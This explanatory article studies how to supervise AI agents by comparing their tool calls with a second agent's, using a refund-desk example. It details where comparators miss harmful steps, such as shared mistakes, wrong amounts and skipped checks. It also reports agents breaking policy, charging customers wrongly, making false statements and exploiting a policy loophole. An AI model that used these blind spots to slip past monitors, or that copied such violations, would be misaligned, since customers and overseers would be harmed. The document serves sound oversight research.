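# Measuring divergence between AI agent actions when many different trajectories are acceptable

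## What does it mean for two agents to disagree?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by acting on other software, for example by looking up records, editing files, writing to customers or issuing payments. Some of these actions are hard to reverse. One way to supervise such an agent is to run a second, separately built agent on the same task, compare what the two would do, and alert a person to review any differences. Engineers applied the same idea to ordinary software decades ago in N-version programming, where several people independently write the same program and the system compares the outputs.

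Disagreement between agents is hard to measure because most tasks have more than one good solution. Two competent clerks handling the same return may open the files in a different order, word the letter differently, or differ over whether to involve a manager, without either doing anything wrong. Flagging every such difference wastes reviewers' time, but ignoring too many lets harmful ones through. Measuring divergence therefore requires some account of which differences matter.

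### Steps, trajectories and states

A step (or action) is one thing an agent does: a call to a tool, together with the arguments it fills in, or a message to a user. After each step the agent receives an observation, such as the record it asked for or the customer's reply. The ordered series of steps and observations is a trajectory. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, writes it as

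$$\tau = (x, s_0, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \dots, a_T, o_T, s_T)$$

where $x$ is the user's request, $a_t$ is the step at time $t$, $o_t$ is the observation that follows it, and $s_0$ and $s_T$ are the states of the environment at the start and the end. The environment state is whatever the steps act on, for instance a shop's order database. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a widely used test of customer-service agents, keep that database hidden from both the agent and the customer. The agent can read or change it only through tool calls.

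*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) sorts an agent's steps into reads, which retrieve information; writes, which change the environment; and communications, which go to the user. Because only writes change the environment, two trajectories with quite different reads and messages can leave it in the same state. An agent can also confirm a change to the user without having made it, so Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. When an agent tells a customer that a flight is booked, for example, the outcome is whether the reservation exists.

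### The primary agent, the second agent and the comparator

The arrangement has three parts. The primary agent is the one whose steps take effect. The second agent gets the same task and proposes its own steps, which nobody carries out. The comparator is the rule or model that compares the two proposals and determines whether to raise an alarm.

*Arguing Machines*, by Fridman, Ding and colleagues, pairs a primary AI system with a second one that learns the same task without any interaction with the first. An "arbitrator" measures how much the two disagree and passes the case to a human supervisor if the disagreement exceeds a fixed threshold. The paper applies this method to image recognition and, in a separate experiment, to car steering. Much of the appeal is that the method doesn't require access to the primary system's internals, since companies that sell AI systems are often reluctant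 to reveal how they work.

An alarm is most useful before the step takes effect. *Think Before You Act* (2026) adds checks to a single agent. The software holds selected proposals until they pass a check, because some mistakes are hard to undo, and returns those that fail to the agent for revision. A comparator can run at the same point, between the proposal and its execution.

Let $h_t$ be everything that happened before step $t$, $a_t$ the primary agent's step, and $b_t$ the second agent's step. The comparator is a function $c(a_t, b_t, h_t)$ that returns 1 for an alarm and 0 for no alarm.

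### Difference and harm

The acceptable set, $A(h_t)$, contains every step that would be fine for the task given the history $h_t$. For example, paying out a refund may be acceptable only after the agent has confirmed that the item qualifies. Similarly, a whole trajectory is acceptable if it would have been a proper way to carry out the task.

A step the primary agent proposes may match or differ from the second agent's step, and it may fall inside or outside the acceptable set. Here, "harmful" means any step outside the set, even one that happens to do no damage. Whether the two agents' steps match does not determine whether the proposed step is acceptable, or vice versa. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) make this point in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* about their own measure, which uses a language model to judge whether two trajectories reach the same outcome. The measure assesses equivalence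 but not correctness, so two equivalent runs can both be wrong.

Comparing the two agents' steps gives four cases. If the steps are the same and acceptable, there is nothing to report. If they differ and both are acceptable, the difference is benign and any alarm is false. If they differ and the primary agent's step is harmful, this is the case the alarm is meant to catch. If they are the same and harmful, the agents share a failure, and the step goes through because there is no difference to detect. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes this last case in ordinary software as "identical incorrect output given the same input".

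A missed harmful step is any step outside the acceptable set that raises no alarm. This can happen because both agents made the same mistake, or because they differed and the comparator wrongly treated the difference as benign. A better comparator can prevent only the second kind of miss.

Sometimes the second agent is the one at fault. Suppose the primary agent correctly refunds $85 and the second agent proposes $80. One of the two steps is wrong, so the agents really do disagree, but whoever answers the alarm will find nothing to fix in the primary agent's step. The alarm still takes up the operator's time, as any other would. Improving the comparator won't help, because the error is in the second agent, which is what needs to improve.

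The image-recognition experiment shows how common each case can be. Fridman and colleagues used two well-known image-recognition networks, ResNet-50 as the primary system and VGG-16 as the second, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Their simple comparator raised an alarm whenever the two networks' top guesses differed, which happened on 23.3% of the images. Their strict score counts only a network's top guess, while their lenient score counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. The sizes of all four cases can be calculated from the error rates they published.

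| Top guesses | Primary system | Strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Right | 66.0% | 73.9% |
| Different | Right | 8.8% | 18.1% |
| Different | Wrong | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Same | Wrong | 10.7% | 2.8% |

Both columns use the same networks, images and alarms, but moving from the strict score to the lenient one raises the share of alarms on acceptable answers from 38% to 78%. Under the strict score, only one label can be right, so all of those unneeded alarms come from the second network's mistakes. Under the lenient score, VGG-16 was wrong on only 10.1% of all images, so on at least 8% of images both networks were right and there was still an alarm. A comparator's false-alarm rate is therefore meaningful only for a particular set of acceptable answers, and a rate measured on tasks with one right answer will understate the rate on tasks with several.

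### Who decides what is acceptable

The acceptable set for a photograph is a list of labels, but nobody writes down the whole set of acceptable actions for an agent. Anthropic recommends test tasks on which two domain experts, working independently, would reach the same pass or fail verdict. That is also a reasonable working test for a single step, but it doesn't produce a list of acceptable actions, and the lists people do write tend to be too short. According to *DynSTEER* (2026), a paper on evaluating agents while they run, existing methods for judging trajectories mostly rely on one reference path, although open-ended tasks often have several valid routes.

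Cao and colleagues found a clear example in the airline tasks of τ-bench. A customer with a family emergency asks to cancel a ticket that the rules do not allow her to cancel. The task's designers had anticipated that an agent might refuse, cancel improperly or change the flight improperly. The agent under test refused, then offered to book her a new flight, which the airline's policy permits. She accepted, but an accident of the simulation ended the conversation before the booking went through. If it had gone through, the benchmark would have marked the run as a failure, because its check treated any change to the database as an error.

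Other cases are harder to classify as acceptable or unacceptable. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 solved a flight-booking problem by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. The run failed the test as written, but Anthropic considers the solution better for the user. The airline might well disagree. The operator must decide whether a loophole is acceptable, even if two agents both choose to use it.

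Yao and colleagues avoid much of this trouble by writing each simulated customer's instructions so that only one final database is possible. They revised the instructions over repeated trial runs until no ambiguity remained. Requests from live customers may be ambiguous and allow more than one final database.

### A refund desk

A small example makes the cases concrete. A customer returns an order worth $100. The shop charges a restocking fee of $15, so the authorised refund is $85. The second agent proposes six steps:

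1. verify the customer
2. look up the order
3. read the refund policy
4. check that the order is eligible
5. refund $85
6. reply to the customer

The primary agent does one of four things instead:

- R1: it reads the policy before looking up the order, and otherwise takes the same steps.
- R2: it skips the eligibility check and refunds $85.
- R3: it refunds $100.
- R4: it passes the case to a human clerk in place of the refund, which the desk's rules allow.

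R1 is a benign difference because reading the policy and looking up the order only retrieve information, and the agent has done both by the time it checks eligibility.

R2 is harmful even though the customer receives the right amount. Its refund call is identical to the one the second agent proposes, but nobody has yet established that the order qualifies. An agent that works this way will sooner or later refund someone who is not entitled to the money. The benchmarks can miss this kind of error too. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a run can earn full marks even if the agent issued a return without the explicit customer confirmation that their shop's policy requires. Cao and colleagues use the term "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the right final state by breaking the rules. Testing three language models on τ-bench, they found at least one violation in 27% to 78% of the runs that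 the benchmark had scored as successes. These violations include many false statements to customers about policy as well as missing checks, so the figures do not measure how common R2 is. A language model judged the runs, but the researchers also read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and upheld about 94% of them.

R3 is the clearest error, a $15 overpayment. It uses the same tools in the same order as the second agent, but one number is wrong. Such errors occur in practice. In one run that Cao and colleagues examined, the customer agreed to pay $69 and the agent charged $209.

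R4 leaves the database least like the second agent's version, since it contains no refund, yet R4 is acceptable. That is only because the desk's rules allow it. In the shop that Yao and colleagues simulate, an agent may transfer a customer to a human only if it cannot handle the request itself, so R4 would break the rules there. Cao and colleagues therefore count needless transfers as violations. The same difference between two agents' steps can thus be harmless under one desk's rules and harmful under another's.

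The size of a difference is therefore a poor guide to whether it matters. R3 changes only one argument but is unacceptable, and R4 is acceptable even though it changes the whole result. A rough written rule is not much better. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent, which is meant to illustrate the format, requires an identity check, a refund of no more than $100 and a confirmation message. Applied to this desk, it would pass the $100 refund and fail the hand-off to the clerk.

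An ideal comparator flags R2 and R3 but not R1 or R4. The table shows its results alongside those of two baselines that ignore the agents, one that always flags and one that never does.

| Method | R1: policy read first | R2: no eligibility check | R3: $100 refund | R4: passed to a clerk | False alarms | Missed harmful steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal comparator | Silent | Alarm | Alarm | Silent | 0 | 0 |
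| Always sounds | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | 2 | 0 |
| Never sounds | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | 0 | 2 |

Both useless alarms get two of the four cases right, and each avoids one kind of error entirely. So a claim that a method raises few false alarms means little without the number of harmful steps it misses, and vice versa.

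## How often do two correct systems give different answers?

Engineers found long ago that correct programs can give different answers even on a task that seems to have only one right answer. Language-model agents are far less predictable than ordinary programs, and a single agent will often do the same task differently on a second attempt.

### Voting between programs

In N-version programming, independently written programs all run on the same input, and software called a voter compares their outputs. If the outputs differ, the voter accepts the majority's answer. With three programs, the other two outvote a faulty one, and the system keeps working. The majority can still be wrong if several teams make the same mistake, a possibility that Knight and Leveson set out to test.

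Voting also fails when there is no majority. *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance* (Vouk and McAllister, 1991) tested several kinds of voter on 20 separately written programs that had not yet gone through final testing. In one group of three unreliable programs, a majority agreed on only 209 of 500 random inputs, and all three outputs differed on the other 291. The paper also tested "consensus voting", which accepts the largest group of matching outputs even without a majority and picks at random if there is a tie. When all three outputs differed, the random pick was right about 30% of the time.

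Each of those inputs had one correct output, so the disagreements came from faults. But a voter compares only the outputs, so when it receives three different ones, it can't determine whether one is correct or all three are.

### The consistent comparison problem

*The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) identifies one way correct programs can disagree. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so two valid ways of doing the same calculation can give slightly different results. The difference is usually too small to matter, but it becomes important when a program compares the result with a fixed value to choose between two actions.

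Suppose a shop recalls a product if at least half of the returned units are faulty. Twelve units have come back to three warehouses over three days, and six of them are faulty:

| Faulty units | North | East | West | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Wednesday | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Two programs calculate the faulty share, both rounding to four decimal places.

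1. Program A works day by day. Each day's faulty units are 2/12 of the returns, which rounds to 0.1667. Three days add up to 0.5001.
2. Program B works warehouse by warehouse. The shares are 4/12, 1/12 and 1/12, which round to 0.3333, 0.0833 and 0.0833. They add up to 0.4999.
3. Both programs compare their result with 0.5.
4. Program A recalls the product and program B leaves it on sale.

The exact share is 0.5, so each program is off by only 0.0001. A programmer could avoid this error here by adding up the whole numbers before dividing, but that doesn't work for calculations on measurements, such as a temperature or an aircraft's speed. Real computers carry many more than four digits, so two programs are less likely to give different answers, but they still can.

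The voter receives one output for a recall and one against, and neither shows the tiny difference that led to them. Many voters treat numbers as matching if they differ by no more than a small tolerance, but a tolerance can't resolve a disagreement over whether to recall.

Rounding the results before the comparison doesn't solve the problem either. To three decimal places, both programs get 0.500 and agree. But rounding moves the dividing point to 0.4995, so 0.4994 (rounded to 0.499) and 0.4996 (rounded to 0.500) lead to opposite decisions. Any rule that turns a range of numbers into two decisions has a dividing point, and two nearly equal results can fall on opposite sides of it.

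Moving the dividing point does not make splits rarer. If the results are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the two programs always differ by 0.0002, they will split about once in 5,000 comparisons wherever the point lies. Over 1,000 unrelated comparisons, the chance of at least one split is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0002)^{1000} \approx 18\%$$

The textbook *Software Fault Tolerance Techniques and Implementation* says the difficulty arises when versions operate independently. If the programs exchanged their results and agreed on a common value before comparing it with 0.5, they would always make the same decision, but an error in one program could then spread to the others, which separate development is meant to prevent. Brilliant and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee that independent programs will get consistent results from such comparisons, and that an N-version system may fail to reach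 a consensus even when none of its programs has failed.

### Multiple correct results

Some specifications allow more than one answer. If a program must find a number whose square is 4, both 2 and −2 are correct. In *A new adjudicator for fault tolerant software applications*, Pullum calls the general problem "multiple correct results" and treats the consistent comparison problem as one of its causes. Pullum considers the lack of a way to handle multiple correct results one of the main limits on the practical use of N-version programming, and describes the cases that don't come from rounding as largely unexplored.

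The available voting methods could do little when correct programs gave different answers. Averaging the correct answers 2 and −2 gives 0, which is wrong. A majority vote works only if most of the programs happen to pick the same correct answer. Consensus voting works better because it chooses at random among tied outputs, so it is always right when all of them are correct, but it can pick a wrong answer if any of them is wrong. Vouk and McAllister also tested systems that check whether each output is acceptable on its own, either before the vote or after it fails.

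A voter only has to output one good answer, but a comparator between two agents has to determine whether a difference is worth a person's time. It can't rely on a majority, because there are only two agents.

### One agent, repeated runs

A language model writes its output piece by piece, usually choosing each piece at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most probable piece. If an agent words its first search differently, it gets different results and may take a different path.

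*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) measured this variation on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require facts from more than one passage. The agent could search for a passage, open it, or give its final answer. Four models attempted each question ten times at temperature 0.7, making 8,000 runs.

| Model | Average number of distinct action sequences in ten runs | Accuracy on questions with one or two sequences | Accuracy on questions with four or more |
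|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% |

How often an alarm would sound depends on how the runs split between sequences, as well as on these counts. Ten runs make 45 pairs. With two sequences, 9 of the pairs (20%) differ if the runs split nine to one, and 25 (56%) differ if they split evenly. With four sequences, between 53% and 82% of pairs differ. So on a question with two sequences, an alarm that sounds at any difference would go off in at least a fifth of comparisons between runs of the same agent.

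Much of this variation seems harmless. Mehta tried 20 of the questions at lower temperatures, with five runs each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.7 sequences at temperature 0.7 and took the same sequence every time at zero, with 85% accuracy at both settings. Llama's average fell from 3.3 sequences to 2.3, and its accuracy stayed at 82%. Twenty questions are too few to rule out a small effect on accuracy.

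*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons why a model can vary even at temperature zero, as Llama did. One is that rounding errors depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers, and another is that the calculation can change with the load on the server. If two options have almost the same score, a tiny error can change which one scores higher, which is the consistent comparison problem occurring within a single model.

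Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task, at temperature zero wherever the model supported it. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants that involves web browsing and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Across runs, the agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order, which the researchers call "what but not when". R1 at the refund desk differs in this way, because the agent reads the policy before it looks up the order.

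Agents behaved more consistently on τ-bench than on GAIA, probably because τ-bench's customer-service tasks offer fewer choices. Newer and larger models were not reliably more consistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. If that is right, benign differences may become more common as agents improve.

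The HotpotQA agents could only look things up. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, tested agents that could also send emails and create calendar events, although only in a simulation. Six models attempted 19 tasks ten times each at temperature 1.0. They averaged between 1.6 and 3.3 distinct tool sequences per task, close to Mehta's figures. Yagubyan also scored how similar each pair of tool sequences was:

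$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer sequence}}$$

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one tool name. The refund desk's procedure has five tool calls before the reply, and R1 swaps two of them. Turning the procedure's sequence into R1's takes two replacements, so the similarity is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The agents in the study had an average similarity of 0.87.

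The arguments varied more. Yagubyan divided the number of argument values that two calls share by the number of distinct values across both. If each call has three arguments and one differs, the calls share two values out of four and score 0.5. The average was 0.69, which partly reflects differences in the choice of tool, since calls to different tools at the same step score zero. The final messages to the user matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

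Argument scores were lowest, at 0.52, on deliberately vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", compared with 0.72 on the others. Vague requests have more acceptable responses, so a comparator should be designed to allow for more benign differences on them.

### Where runs first differ

In Yagubyan's experiment, even the hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average, so it is not very surprising that 60% of first differences occurred in the first two steps. Mehta found that Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on 50.5% of questions, compared with only 4% to 6% for Claude's and GPT-5's. The figure for all four models together was 18.8%.

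Mehta also reports that, on half of the questions, two of Claude's runs agreed at the second step only 74% of the time. This measure and the earlier one must define disagreement differently, because if Claude's runs separated that early on only about one question in twenty, pairs of runs would agree much more often. An agent can therefore look very consistent or quite inconsistent depending on what counts as the same step.

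### Does variation signal failure?

All four models in Mehta's experiment were less accurate on the questions where their runs varied more, partly because hard questions lead to both more variation and more mistakes. Among the 132 easiest questions, the gap in accuracy between consistent and inconsistent questions shrank to 16.5 percentage points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5, and disappeared for Claude. Variation is thus a weak sign of error, and may not be a sign of error for some models.

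Even on questions with four or more sequences, the most common answer was more often right than wrong for all of the four models except Gemini. For Llama, such questions made up 52% of the set, and the most common answer was right on nearly three-quarters of them.

Consistent runs can also be wrong. On 5.5% to 10% of questions, depending on the model, the runs followed at most two different sequences and the most common answer was marked wrong. On the hardest questions, about 30% of these answers were correct but worded differently from the answer key, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul". The rest were real errors that the agent kept repeating, which helps explain why taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2 percentage points.

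Yagubyan found a stronger link between success and the choice of tools. Agents succeeded 90.2% of the time when their tool sequences had a similarity of at least 0.90, and 61.2% of the time when the similarity was lower. Variation in tool arguments was not significantly related to success, and Yagubyan concludes that it is benign.

That conclusion is too strong to base an alarm on. The scoring required certain tools to appear in each run, which built in some link between tool choice and success. It checked only the key arguments, and only against broad patterns. A weak average relationship can also hide a few costly errors. R3, the $15 overpayment at the refund desk, differs from the correct refund in a single argument.

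### An agent's difference from itself

None of these experiments measured how many of the differences between two separately built agents are benign. Self-variation does, however, put a minimum on how often two agents will differ. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the primary agent takes sequence $i$ on a given task, and $q_i$ the probability that the second agent does. If they run independently, the probability that they differ is

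$$D_{PS} = 1 - \sum_i p_i q_i$$

Two runs of the primary agent differ with probability $D_{PP} = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, and two runs of the second agent with probability $D_{SS} = 1 - \sum_i q_i^2$. Subtracting the average of these from $D_{PS}$ gives

$$D_{PS} - \frac{D_{PP} + D_{SS}}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$$

The right-hand side is never negative. Two agents therefore differ from each other at least as often as they differ from themselves, on average.

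Suppose the primary agent at the refund desk reads the policy first in 50% of its runs and the second agent does so in 30%, and they otherwise take the same steps. The two agents will differ in 50% of cases. But two runs of the primary agent also differ 50% of the time, and two runs of the second agent differ 42% of the time, for an average of 46%. Only the remaining 4 percentage points come from a difference between the agents. An operator who saw only the 50% might wrongly conclude that the two agents handle returns very differently.

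Agents built on different models can differ by much more than this minimum. Mehta ran the same four models on 50 programming tasks, five times each. GPT-5 took an average of 10.5 steps per task and Gemini took 81.8. Mehta did not report success rates for the full set of 50 tasks, so we can't tell how many of these differences were benign.

An operator can estimate the baseline by running each agent several times on the same past cases. These runs also help interpret individual alarms. If the second agent reads the policy first in three out of ten runs, the operator has little reason to flag the primary agent for doing so.

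But how often an agent takes a step doesn't determine whether the step is acceptable. If the second agent skipped the eligibility check in three out of ten runs, R2 would look just as ordinary, but it would still be harmful. Handing the case to a clerk, as in R4, is allowed even if the second agent rarely does it. Ten runs may be too few to measure how rare hand-offs are. If none of the ten includes one, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

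## What does matching the actions themselves get right and wrong?

The most direct comparator checks whether the two agents made the same tool calls. It needs only a few lines of ordinary code, costs almost nothing to run, and gives the same result every time. Software for testing agents already includes several versions of it. A developer writes down the calls a task should take, known as the reference trajectory, and the software compares the agent's run with it. An operator supervising a live agent can instead use the second agent's trajectory as the reference, but it deserves less trust than a developer's because nobody has checked it.

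### From strict to loose matching

LangChain's *Agent Evals*, the documentation for an agent-testing package, describes strict, unordered, superset and subset matching. *Evaluation Criteria*, part of the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), describes exact, in-order and any-order matching, as does Microsoft's *Agent evaluators*. Some of these differ only in details such as how they treat messages, so the seven names cover five rules.

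| Mode | Must the order match? | May calls be missing? | May there be extra calls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, or exact | Yes | No | No |
| In order | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unordered | No | No | No |
| Superset, or any order | No | No | Yes |
| Subset | No | Yes | No |

LangChain's "unordered" mode and ADK's "any order" mode treat extra calls differently, despite their similar names. If the primary agent follows the refund procedure correctly and then sends the customer another $15, LangChain's mode rejects the run because of the extra call, while ADK's accepts it.

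A guide to ADK on skills.sh warns that language models often make calls nobody asked for, such as running a web search after saving a user's preferences, and that these calls make exact matching fail. It therefore recommends the looser modes, which allow extra calls. This is sensible for testing whether an agent did its job, but an alarm also has to catch an agent that does its job and then does something harmful. Allowing extra reads but not extra writes might be a better compromise.

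The next table applies the five rules to the refund desk. The second agent's steps are the reference, and the comparator checks the tools and their arguments but not the wording of the reply.

| Mode | R1: policy read first | R2: no eligibility check | R3: $100 refund | R4: passed to a clerk | False alarms | Missed harmful steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, or exact | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | 2 | 0 |
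| In order | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | 2 | 0 |
| Unordered | Silent | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | 1 | 0 |
| Superset, or any order | Silent | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | 1 | 0 |
| Subset | Silent | Silent | Alarm | Alarm | 1 | 1 |

Strict matching flags all four runs, so on these cases it does no better than a check that flags everything. Its one advantage is that it flags every difference between tool calls, so it misses a harmful call only if both agents make the same mistake. This doesn't extend to the reply, because LangChain's strict mode allows the content of messages to differ. An agent could make all the right calls, promise the customer something false, and still pass.

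Ignoring the order removes the false alarm on R1. Subset matching misses R2 because skipping a check doesn't add any calls. None of the modes gets R4 right, since a hand-off both leaves out the refund and adds a call that the second agent didn't make.

### Comparing arguments

The results for R3 depend on comparing arguments, because only its amount is wrong. By default, LangChain treats two calls as equal only if both the tool and the arguments are the same. Microsoft's evaluator lets the developer list tool names alone or add parameters. With names alone, all five modes would miss R3. Subset matching would then do worse than flagging nothing, because it would flag only R4, which is acceptable, and miss both harmful runs.

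Requiring every argument to match has the opposite problem. Yagubyan's agents often filled in arguments differently from one run to the next, and two agents looking for the same fact will rarely type the same search. Some tools therefore let the developer set a different rule for each kind of call. A sample configuration for Potato, a data-annotation program, ignores the arguments of searches but checks those of other calls. At the refund desk, an operator could require the order number and amount to match exactly but ignore the wording of searches.

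This works only if the operator thinks of every argument that matters. A sample refund check in Pydantic's *Agentic Evaluators*, the documentation for another testing package, requires the right order number but doesn't mention the amount, so it would pass R3. The sample is only meant to show the format, but a real configuration could easily have the same gap.

Pydantic's package also ignores failed calls by default and never counts calls that are still waiting for approval. That suits a test of a finished run, but an alarm that should sound before a step takes effect has to compare calls that haven't run yet. An operator would also want to know about a failed attempt to refund a stranger's order.

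A good matching rule can require a lot of knowledge, as it does for agents that operate phones. Their actions include screen positions, and two taps on the same button do the same thing even if they land on different pixels. *AndroidControl-Curated* (Leung, Xi and Zuo, 2025) therefore counts a tap as correct if it lands anywhere inside the right button. *ElderBench* (2026) allows an error of 50 pixels. *Learning with Challenges* (2026) treats "tap" and "touch" as the same action and ignores capital letters and punctuation in typed text, but requires scroll directions to match exactly. One of the rules in *AnchorGUI* (2026) accepts a tap on an on-screen Back button in place of the phone's own back command.

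Two separately built agents may need similar translation rules if their tools have different names. Each rule depends on someone knowing that two calls have the same effect. A tolerance that is harmless for taps may be too loose for money. For example, the simulated refund desk in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) has a checker that flags any refund that is wrong by even one cent.

### Measuring the size of a difference

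The five modes give only a yes or a no. Other measures give a number, so that a comparator can treat a small difference differently from a large one. Bouchard and Chauhan use three that look only at action types, meaning the name of the tool or the fact that the agent sent a message. They define them as similarities and average them over several runs. For one run of each agent, the corresponding distances are

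$$d_{\text{edit}} = \frac{\mathrm{ED}(\sigma_P, \sigma_S)}{\max(T_P, T_S)}$$

$$d_{\text{Jaccard}} = 1 - \frac{|U_P \cap U_S|}{|U_P \cup U_S|}$$

$$d_{\text{JS}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v q_P(v)\log_2\frac{q_P(v)}{m(v)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_v q_S(v)\log_2\frac{q_S(v)}{m(v)}$$

The subscripts $P$ and $S$ stand for the primary and second agents. All three distances run from 0 (no difference) to 1.

- **Normalised edit distance** is one minus the similarity score that Yagubyan used. $\mathrm{ED}$ is the smallest number of edits between the ordered lists of action types, $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_S$, and $T_P$ and $T_S$ are the lengths of the lists.
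- **Jaccard distance** compares the sets of action types that each agent used, $U_P$ and $U_S$. It is the share of types that only one of the agents used, out of all the types that either used. It ignores order and repetition.
- **Jensen-Shannon divergence** compares frequencies. $q_P(v)$ is the share of the primary agent's steps that are of type $v$, $q_S(v)$ is the same for the second agent, and $m(v)$ is the average of the two. It ignores order but takes some account of repetition.

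The refund procedure has six steps, including the reply. R1 differs from it by two edits, so its edit distance is 2/6, or 0.33. R2 needs one deletion and R4 one replacement, so both score 1/6, or 0.17. R3 uses the same tools in the same order, so it scores 0.

Any of the three measures can also include arguments by treating "refund $85" and "refund $100" as different types. The table gives each measure with and without arguments, again ignoring the wording of the reply.

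| Distance from the second agent's run | R1: policy read first | R2: no eligibility check | R3: $100 refund | R4: passed to a clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance, types only | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Jaccard, types only | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Jensen-Shannon, types only | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Edit distance, with arguments | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Jaccard, with arguments | 0 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
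| Jensen-Shannon, with arguments | 0 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

When only action types are compared, the harmless reordering has the largest edit distance. The other two measures correctly ignore the reordering, but they give their highest score to the hand-off, which is also acceptable. The wrong refund (R3) looks identical to the right one on all three measures, so no cut-off can catch it without also flagging a perfect match.

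Adding the arguments makes R3 visible but doesn't separate it from R4. The two runs get the same score on all three measures because each replaces one call with another. The formulas don't account for the fact that one replacement costs the shop $15 and the other is allowed.

Pydantic's package has a different graded score, which produces an even stranger ranking. It finds the longest series of tool names that appears in both runs in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has length $L$, the score is

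$$F_1 = \frac{2L}{T_P + T_S}$$

where 1 means a perfect match. If the reply counts as a call, R1 and R4 both score 10/12, or 0.83. R2 scores 10/11, or 0.91, and R3 scores 1. Both harmful runs are therefore closer to the reference than either of the acceptable ones. An operator who lowered the cut-off to stop the false alarms would lose both real ones first.

Long tasks make single errors harder to see. Skipping one check in a 60-step trajectory gives an edit distance of only 0.017. Repeated calls can also be hard to detect. If the primary agent issued the same $85 refund twice, the Jaccard distance would be 0 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence about 0.01, even though the shop would have paid twice what it owed. The edit distance would be larger, at 0.14.

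### False alarms at a simulated support desk

Mohammadi's experiment shows how a matching rule can look perfect in a test and then do badly on a real agent. The simulated desk follows nearly the same procedure as the one used here, but its fifth step can be either a refund or an escalation to a human. Mohammadi wrote a rule that requires exactly this sequence and tried it on runs from a fixed script, some with a deliberate error.

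The sequence rule caught all 50 runs in which the script looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy. An existing checker with eight separate rules had missed all 50 because a repeated lookup broke none of its rules. The sequence rule also raised no false alarms on the correct scripted runs, but this was guaranteed because the rule copies the script.

A language model then handled 60 cases at the same desk. The eight-rule checker and a check of the final outcome both passed 47 of these runs, but the sequence rule flagged 27 of those 47, or 57%.

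Careful reviewers could disagree about whether 17 of the 27 are false alarms. In those runs, the agent passed the case to a human without checking eligibility first. The desk's written procedure requires an eligibility check before any money moves, and no money moved. But under the same procedure, the agent is also supposed to escalate when the customer is not eligible, which is hard to know without checking.

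The other 10 runs made all the required calls in the right order and broke the rule only by repeating some, mostly by escalating the same case more than once. A looser version of the rule, which allowed extra calls, accepted these 10 and still flagged the 17. So the strict rule falsely flagged between 21% and 57% of the 47 runs that had passed the other checks, depending on how many of the 17 were acceptable. These results come from one fairly small model on 60 cases, and the other checks can't detect every kind of fault. The rule also had the advantage of a fixed reference, whereas a second agent's actions could vary from run to run.

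### Comparison with human verdicts

Research on phone agents offers a more direct test, because people have judged some of the same runs that a matching rule scored. *LlamaTouch* (2024) ran four agents on 496 tasks in real Android apps. It compared the agents' actions with one recorded human demonstration of each task, and had people judge whether each agent had completed the task.

The human judges counted 121 successes across the four agents. Exact matching recognised none of them, and a looser rule that allowed extra actions between the demonstrated ones recognised one. But a third method, which checked whether the agent had reached a few key screens by any route, recognised 79% of them on average.

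Exact matching still agreed with the human judges on about 94% of runs. But these early agents failed about 94% of the time, so a rule that rejected every run would have agreed about as often. Today's agents succeed much more often, so that rule would now agree with people far less.

Matching a whole trajectory is especially harsh because a single different step spoils the match. If each step of a successful run had a 90% chance of matching the demonstration, independently of the others, a seven-step run would match completely only 48% of the time. Many benchmarks therefore score each step separately. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, a 2026 paper, still does this. Its method gives the agent the reference history before each step, so an unusual early choice doesn't affect later comparisons.

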